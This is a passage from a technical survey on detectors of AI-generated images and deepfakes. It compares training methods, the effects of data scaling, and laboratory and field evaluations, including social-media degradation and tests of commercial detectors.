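The number of generators does not fully explain the results. The detector trained on RED140 did much worse than the one trained on GenImage, even though RED140 has far more generators, but RED140 contains only about 1,000 images from each. The RED140 detector used the same network and training procedure as the best detector, so the difference between those two comes from the data. Park and Owens also found that variety improved accuracy more than it improved average precision, and they suggest that variety helps set the threshold correctly.

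They disagree with Ojha and colleagues on one point of method. They consistently got worse results when they left a pretrained network unchanged than when they trained all of it. Both findings may be right, because full training with one generator lets the network reduce its features to a single trace, a shortcut that no longer works with thousands of generators.

At 89.2% accuracy, about one image in nine still gets the wrong label. Park and Owens write that the error rates are too high for many critical uses, and that they do not intend the dataset for training detectors to use directly on images in circulation.

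Their detectors also handled compression, blurring, resizing, rotation and padding better than earlier detectors did. They had applied random sequences of such operations to the training images, so this result again covers ordinary processing similar to the processing in the training data.

### Learning more from one generator

Other researchers still train on fakes from a single generator but try to stop the detector from learning only that generator's traces. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that face-swap detectors show the same asymmetry that Ojha and colleagues observed. Early in training, the error on real images was about 100 times the error on fakes, because the training set contained only a few kinds of fake and these were easy to recognise. Nearly all the variation in the trained detector's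 features lay along two directions.

Their remedy, called Effort, restricts how far training can alter a pretrained network. It uses the singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size. Effort freezes the large components, which hold most of what the network learned in pretraining, and trains only the small ones. Two penalty terms keep the components at right angles and preserve the overall size of the weights. Training one component per matrix worked best for detecting generated images.

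Effort, trained only on ProGAN fakes, averaged 95.2% accuracy over the 19 test sets, but scored 69.2% on guided diffusion. Training all of CLIP's weights gave an average of 86.2%, far above the 60.6% that Ojha and colleagues measured for full training, so the severity of the problem depends a good deal on the training recipe. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) has since raised the average to 97.3% under the same conditions. These high scores come from a benchmark of older generators, on which the detector with unchanged CLIP features also scored above 80%. That detector scored 54% on Park and Owens's newer set.

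#### Ignoring the features of real images

Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, take the opposite view and deliberately make "real" the default. They argue that the features a detector associates with real images often reflect how the images were collected. In one popular training set, the real photographs had been compressed as WebP and the matching fakes had not, so detectors learned to treat traces of WebP as a sign of authenticity. A forger could exploit this by saving a fake as a WebP file.

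With positive scores for real images, the last step of such a detector is

$$f(x) = b - \sum_i w_i\, h_i(x), \qquad h_i(x) \ge 0,$$

where the $h_i$ are the network's final features. A feature with a positive weight $w_i$ counts as evidence of a fake, and one with a negative weight as evidence of a real photograph. Rajan and Lee first train the detector normally. They then retrain only this last step and replace any negative weight with zero, so that no feature can raise the score above $b$.

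This partly closes the acceptance region. Suppose $b = 1$ and the features $h_1$ and $h_2$ have weights 2 and 0. The detector accepts an image if $h_1$ is below 0.5, whatever the value of $h_2$, so the region is bounded along $h_1$, the direction of the fake trace, but not along $h_2$.

The change raised the average precision of a detector by Corvi and colleagues, trained on LDM images, from 57% to 99% on images from the newer generator FLUX. Another test used real photographs in which an image editor had replaced regions covering half the pixels with generated content. The test had 20 real images for each altered one, so guessing would have given an average precision of about 5%. The original detector reached 6%, and the retrained detector reached 97%.

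The retrained detector still associates the wrong features with fakes. Enlarging a real photograph made the detector more likely to call it fake, so this ordinary operation causes more false alarms. A forger can no longer evade the detector by adding signs of authenticity, but can still do so by removing traces of forgery.

### Artificial outliers

If collected fakes leave most of feature space empty, a designer can create examples there and label them "not pristine". Even a few can affect a large region in an RBF-kernel SVM. In the earlier example with three pristine points and one manipulated point, empty space counted as pristine, so a forger could evade detection by moving the manipulated point 1.05 in any direction. Adding three outliers labeled manipulated, each at least 5 from every other point, changes the constant $b$ to $(3-4)/7 \approx -0.14$. Empty space now counts as manipulated,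 including the space between the outliers. The detector accepts only points within $\sqrt{\ln 8} \approx 1.44$ of a pristine example, so the forger has to move the point at least 3.56.

Too many outliers cause false alarms. With 1,000 of them, the accepted radius falls to 0.83, so new genuine photographs have to resemble the training examples much more closely to be accepted.

Other classifiers gain less. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a point between the outliers pristine if the closest training example is pristine, however far away that example is. Enclosing one pristine example in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d + 1$ outliers, which is 687 for the SPAM features. If those 687 are spread evenly at a distance of 2 from the pristine example, the boundary of the accepted region is 1 away from it at the closest points but 686 away at the corners. Bringing the corners closer takes far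 more outliers, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension, as in the covering count.

In a neural network, no single constant determines the label of every point far from the training data. Hein and colleagues found points that the network classified with very high confidence close to almost every noise image they tried, so a network that labels an outlier correctly may still mislabel points near it. A designer could search around each outlier for the point that the network scores as most pristine and train on that point as well, which would add as much computation as adversarial training does.

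In practice, useful outliers lie close to real images. Detectors of swapped faces often train on "self-blended" images, made by blending a photograph of a face with a slightly altered copy of itself. This reproduces the seam that face-swapping software leaves, without swapping the face. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) trained a detector on 25,000 real images and 25,000 self-blended ones, with no deepfakes. Its average AUC was 0.913, higher than that of leading methods trained on a standard set of deepfakes.

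The protection depends on the fake having such a seam. In Yan and colleagues' comparisons, an earlier detector trained on self-blended images had an AUC of 0.95 for one face-swapping program, MobileSwap, but 0.59, little better than guessing, for another, FaceDancer. Fakes that lack the seam can thus fall between the outliers and the real images.

### Whether larger datasets will close the gap

All these detectors may have had too little training data. The best evidence for this explanation comes from ScaleDF, a collection of 5.8 million real images from 51 sources and 8.8 million fakes made by 102 methods. According to *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, the ScaleDF researchers argue that performance follows a power law in the amount and diversity of fake data.

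Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same factor. If that factor were two, going from 10% errors to 1% would take about 2,000 times as much data, so the error rate can fall steadily as data is added and still not reach the target in practice.

In other experiments, the gains from more data leveled off sooner. Park and Owens saw little further gain beyond about 1,000 generators of one type. The detector trained on self-blended images improved with more real images only up to about 5,000 files. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), which describes a single model for several kinds of fake, reports a decline. When the researchers added data from ScaleDF, increasing the deepfake training set from 2.3 million to 16.3 million samples, relative AUC on deepfakes fell by 4.9%. The paper attributes this to the balance and quality of the data, and reports that adding data for one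 kind of fake usually helps with that kind but can interfere with others. On unattacked images, then, new kinds of data still help, but more of the same kind soon stops helping and can make detection worse.

All of these curves describe fakes that nobody altered to evade the detector. There is less evidence about attacked images, partly because researchers publish many new detectors and relatively few tests of their robustness, as Demchenko and colleagues point out. The available evidence suggests that wider training data improves robustness little or not at all. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four detectors on suitable data, and attacks with full knowledge of the detectors still defeated all four. In the letter experiment of Stutz and colleagues, adding training images without adversarial training hardly changed how often unrestricted attacks succeeded.

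The table sets out what each method achieved in these experiments.

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected attacked images | Known attacks and ordinary processing that resembles them | A new attack computed against the retrained detector | Not measured; AUC without attacks fell from 1 to 0.99 |
| Adversarial training | Attacks up to the trained size, including adaptive ones, when training succeeds | Larger or different changes | Lower accuracy on unattacked images; 2.5% false alarms in the two-measurement example |
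| More generators | Many unseen generators, and ordinary processing applied in training | An adaptive attacker; quite new types of generator | 11% errors on unseen generators, false alarms and missed fakes combined |
| Ignoring features of real images | WebP compression, partly generated images, newer generators of the same family | Removal of the fake traces | Enlarged real photographs look more fake |
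| Artificial outliers | Fakes that share the artificial trace | Fakes without that trace, and the gaps between outliers | Grows as outliers crowd the pristine examples |

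## How detectors fail on images in circulation

Someone checking a suspicious image online usually has a copy that other people have cropped, captioned and reposted, and that several platforms have compressed, rather than the original file. They also don't know whether a program generated it, or which one. Tests on such images measure how well detectors work on inputs their designers did not choose, but they seldom show why a detector failed.

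### Deepfakes that people reported in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people flagged in 2024 as possibly made or altered with AI. The material came from posts flagged by X users and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service that served journalists and fact-checkers before it opened to the public.

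Seven people labelled the items "real", "fake" or "unknown". They looked for the original source or a published fact-check, and for signs of fakery such as merged fingers and misspelled text. They dropped the items labelled "unknown" and any images that did not show a photorealistic face. When the team's leader rechecked a sample of the images, the leader changed 9% of the labels, but none from "real" to "fake" or from "fake" to "real". The final set has 1,208 fake images and 767 real ones.

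The next table gives the results for three open-source image detectors. UFD is a version of Ojha and colleagues' detector, which uses unchanged CLIP features. DistilDIRE is related to DIRE but smaller. NPR detects patterns that generators leave between neighbouring pixels when they enlarge an image.

| Detector | AUC on its original tests | AUC on the 2024 images | Fakes labelled real | Genuine images labelled fake |
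|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.1% | 99% |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 13% | 83% |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 71% | 22% |

Chandra and colleagues describe this as an average fall of 45%, but the detectors lost more than nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing. Two labelled most images fake, and the third labelled most of them real. Moving the threshold would have changed the kind of error but could hardly have helped, because the scores no longer separated real images from fake ones.

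Retraining on 60% of the collection and testing on the rest helped with video and audio. The best video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and the three audio detectors rose from between 0.43 and 0.58 to between 0.88 and 0.92. The image detectors barely improved. UFD and DistilDIRE ended at 0.56. For NPR the paper gives both 0.73 and 0.55, but only the lower figure fits the reported average gain of 4.5% for image detectors. Chandra and colleagues attribute the poor image results to the small number of training images, about 1,200. That is plausible, although there were only slightly more video files, each with many frames. All the material dates from 2024, so these gains are weak evidence of how well retrained detectors would handle fakes from later generators.

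Commercial detectors did much better, although the companies had not seen the test data. The three best image detectors had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90. The published figures imply that they wrongly flagged only about 1% to 4% of the genuine images. Such settings protect honest users, but the detectors missed 21%, 29% and 36% of the fakes, even without any attack.

When fakes are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong about most of the images it flags. One of these detectors was right about 99% of the images it flagged in a collection that was 61% fake. If only 1% of the images were fake and its error rates stayed the same, it would be right about roughly 40% of those it flagged.

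### What uploading does to an image

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) measured how social networks affect detection by uploading 60,000 images to Facebook, X and Telegram and testing six detectors on the downloaded copies. The detectors were trained on other images, which the researchers had not uploaded to these platforms.

The platforms compress images and shrink large ones. The average MSE was 9.3 for X, 15.5 for Telegram and 17.6 for Facebook, while the laboratory attack on the median-filtering SVM needed only 0.22. By this measure, an ordinary upload changes an image 40 to 80 times as much as the attack does, though not in a direction chosen to evade the detector.

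The next table gives the percentage of faces that five of the detectors labelled correctly before and after an upload to Facebook. The fakes come from StyleGAN2, and all the detectors were trained on images from it.

| Detector | Fakes, before | Fakes, after | Real faces, before | Real faces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| P2G | 93 | 2 | 99 | 100 |
| MISLNet | 100 | 72 | 99 | 41 |
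| CLIP-D | 94 | 80 | 95 | 79 |
| R50-ND | 100 | 85 | 100 | 96 |

After the upload, NPR and P2G labelled nearly every face as real. MISLNet, the Bayar and Stamm network that also appeared in the laboratory attacks, labelled most of the real faces as fake. The same processing produced opposite errors, as one would expect if training had not determined how these detectors label compressed images.

X provides a useful control because it does not alter images of up to 768×768 pixels. The NPR detector recognised 43% of the small images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 both before and after an upload to X, but only 8% after an upload to Facebook. Facebook's processing must have caused that drop, rather than some other difference between the test sets.

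Training on similarly processed images seems to help. P2G and CLIP-D both build on CLIP, but only CLIP-D's training included JPEG compression, and Dell'Anna and colleagues think this probably explains why P2G did so much worse. They also cite earlier work on faces in which retraining on shared images preserved accuracy. However, platforms often change their processing, so designers would have to keep retraining their detectors.

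#### Reposting, printing and photographing

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms. They also made "re-digitised" copies by scanning or photographing a printout, or photographing a screen or projection.

Of the 17 detectors tested, 14 recognised fewer fakes after the images had been shared, and 12 labelled more of the real images correctly. Most detectors therefore became more likely to label an image "real". The most extreme case was SAFE, which recognised 98% of the fakes before sharing and 0.9% afterwards.

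Re-digitising lowered the detection of fakes for 16 of the 17 detectors. DIRE recognised 90% of fakes both before and after sharing, but only 1.4% of the re-digitised ones. This may be because a photograph of a screen contains the noise and colour processing of a real camera. Li and colleagues still count a photographed fake as fake because they label each image by its original source. AIDE, a detector that combines several kinds of features, recognised between 75% and 79% of fakes in all three conditions.

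Neither experiment tests screenshots separately. A screenshot involves no lens or sensor, so the results for photographed screens may not apply to it.

Volunteers in the same study also did worse on shared images, recognising 65% of generated everyday scenes in their original form and 47% after sharing. This matters for field tests because their labels depend partly on human judgement.

An analyst can sometimes recover lost traces by finding a better copy of the image. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) cites research finding that the first copy to appear online tended to give more reliable results, and proposes judging an image from several of its versions together.

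### Independent tests of commercial detectors

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects political fakes and alleged fakes from social media. The text lists 214 fake images and 18 genuine ones, but the reported results are consistent with 200 fake and 32 genuine.

Twelve academic detectors, all trained on a recent collection of faces, had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.75 on the images. Three detectors from a US government research programme did worse, with AUCs between 0.30 and 0.57, and labelled at least 81% of the fakes as real. One of these three was trained on ProGAN images, like the detector by Wang and colleagues.

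The nine commercial image tools, tested in September 2025, varied widely in accuracy. Reality Defender scored 93.5% with an AUC of 0.96, while two others were right about half the time. Several companies advertised accuracies above 98%, but four of the nine tools scored below 65%. Only four tools beat the 86% accuracy that labelling every image fake would have achieved.

Accuracy can mislead in such an unbalanced collection. Incode's tool, which rejects images without a sufficiently large face, correctly classified 91% of the images it accepted, but its AUC was only 0.53, so its scores hardly separated the two classes.

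Most of the errors were again fakes labelled as real. Judging by the published rates, AI or Not, Is It AI, Hive and a tool called Deepfake Detector each wrongly flagged at most one genuine image, but they labelled 12%, 12%, 18.5% and 58.5% of the fakes as real, respectively. The test had only about 32 genuine images, so even a tool that flagged none of them could have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

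Videos were harder to classify. The three commercial tools that accept them had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.78, and Hive's tool labelled 66% of the fake videos as real.

OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model rather than a forensic one, had the highest AUC on images, 0.97. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from searching the web. A model can recognize a famous fake by finding a fact-check, without detecting any traces in the pixels, but this would not help with an image that nobody has discussed yet. GPT-5 still labelled 18% of the fakes as real at the standard threshold.

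These results also depend on how each study defines a fake. Lin and colleagues counted memes, cartoons and ordinary photo editing as fake, while Chandra and colleagues excluded cartoons and counted a photograph with added text or stickers as real unless AI had altered it. Some of the fakes that detectors missed in the political test may therefore contain no generated content.

Other evaluations had similar results. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 new deepfakes, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark that includes commercial detectors, calls the evidence on whether laboratory accuracy carries over to real-world data "consistently discouraging".

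### An open contest in 2026

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tried to reproduce the difficulties of images in circulation under controlled conditions. Its data set contains 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated images from 42 generators. The organisers supplied training images from 20 openly available generators and kept most of the best open models, along with commercial models, for the later stages. They also distorted half of the validation and test images with one to five operations in a row, such as blurring, noise and compression, and used different sets of operations at each stage.

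The first two entries described in the report relied on broad coverage and very large networks. The MICV team assembled millions of training images and combined six pretrained networks. Ant International trained two networks of seven billion parameters each on about a million images, applying up to six distortions to each image. Its system processes only about two images per second on a high-end graphics processor, which would be slow for a large platform.

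The contest ranks entries by AUC, so it does not test whether a team can choose a good threshold in advance. Poor thresholds were a weakness of several commercial tools in the political test. Hive, for example, had an AUC of 0.94 but labelled 18.5% of the fakes as real.

The organisers included some hostile changes, such as attacks that erase invisible watermarks, and used their own detectors to find the most damaging distortions. But all the teams classified the same fixed images, so nobody computed new attacks against the finished entries.

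### Evidence of deliberate evasion

Neither Deepfake-Eval-2024 nor the political collection identifies any item that someone altered to pass a detector. This is very weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the labels record only whether an item is fake, not whether its maker tried it on a detector first. Establishing deliberate evasion would require evidence such as an earlier version that the detector caught or the forger's own account.

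People often alter media for reasons unrelated to evading detectors. Chandra and colleagues found that retrained audio detectors missed many more fakes when music played in the background, and they note that people who make deepfakes commonly add music. A forger might add it to fool a detector, hide flaws from listeners or make the clip more dramatic. The motive for captioning an image can be just as unclear, and the retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on images with text over them.

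If a forger makes a tiny computed change to an image and then posts it on Facebook, the upload changes the image much more. This may well undo the attack, but it also makes the forger's change very difficult to find.

Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their data because forgers could use it to develop fakes that escape detection. Until May 2027, only people who can show that they work on deepfake detection or at a research institution may download it.

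### Why the cause of a failure is hard to establish

Field collections contain only items that somebody suspected and that the researchers could label with confidence. The most convincing forgeries may never arouse suspicion, or the researchers may discard them as "unknown". Suppose 1,000 fakes are in circulation and nobody suspects 300 of them. A detector that catches 71% of the other 700 and none of the 300 has a true detection rate of about 50%, but a field test would measure 71%. Field tests can also underestimate the detection rate, because people tended to send TrueMedia.org items they found hard to judge, so easy fakes may be under-represented.

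When detectors fail on items that do enter a collection, several causes usually overlap. A fake may come from a new generator, carry a caption and have passed through three platforms. Retraining sometimes separates these causes. Before retraining, two video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Retraining on data that included such videos reduced the gap to 5.4%, so unfamiliar generators had probably caused most of it. For videos altered outside the face, the gap grew from 17.4% to 35.5% after retraining. More examples did not fix this weakness, perhaps because many video detectors analyze mainly faces.

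Testing detectors with further processing is less informative when the images come from social media. When Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred, recoloured and rotated the political images, most detectors' AUCs changed by less than 10%. The researchers suggest that the images had already undergone similar processing. Many of the academic and government detectors were also close to chance before these changes, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

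Lin and colleagues found that the frequency patterns of real images in their collection also differ substantially from those of real images in laboratory data sets. A one-class detector fitted to laboratory photographs might therefore reject many genuine images from social media.

### Comparison with the laboratory record

Field tests and laboratory experiments both show that detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, and that the label given to such inputs depends on the detector. NPR and MISLNet erred in opposite directions on the same uploaded faces. This is consistent with the argument about unexplored regions, but also with the explanation that NPR relies on a fragile trace and labels an image real once compression has removed it. The field tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because none of them measured how far the misclassified images were from the training examples.

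Ordinary changes to an image mostly remove the information that a detector uses, which lowers its AUC towards 0.5. An attack aimed at a detector can reverse its ranking, and the attacks by Eddoubi and colleagues pushed every detector's AUC to 0.05 or below. But an AUC far below 0.5 does not prove that there was an attack. On the political images, one commercial tool scored 0.39 and one government detector scored 0.30, and a mismatch between their training data and these images could explain both results.

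Attacks computed against a particular detector have the strongest laboratory evidence, but field evidence of them is missing. Platforms and detection services could help fill this gap by checking their own records for accounts that submitted a series of nearly identical images whose scores moved steadily towards "real". Ordinary reposting would not easily explain that pattern.
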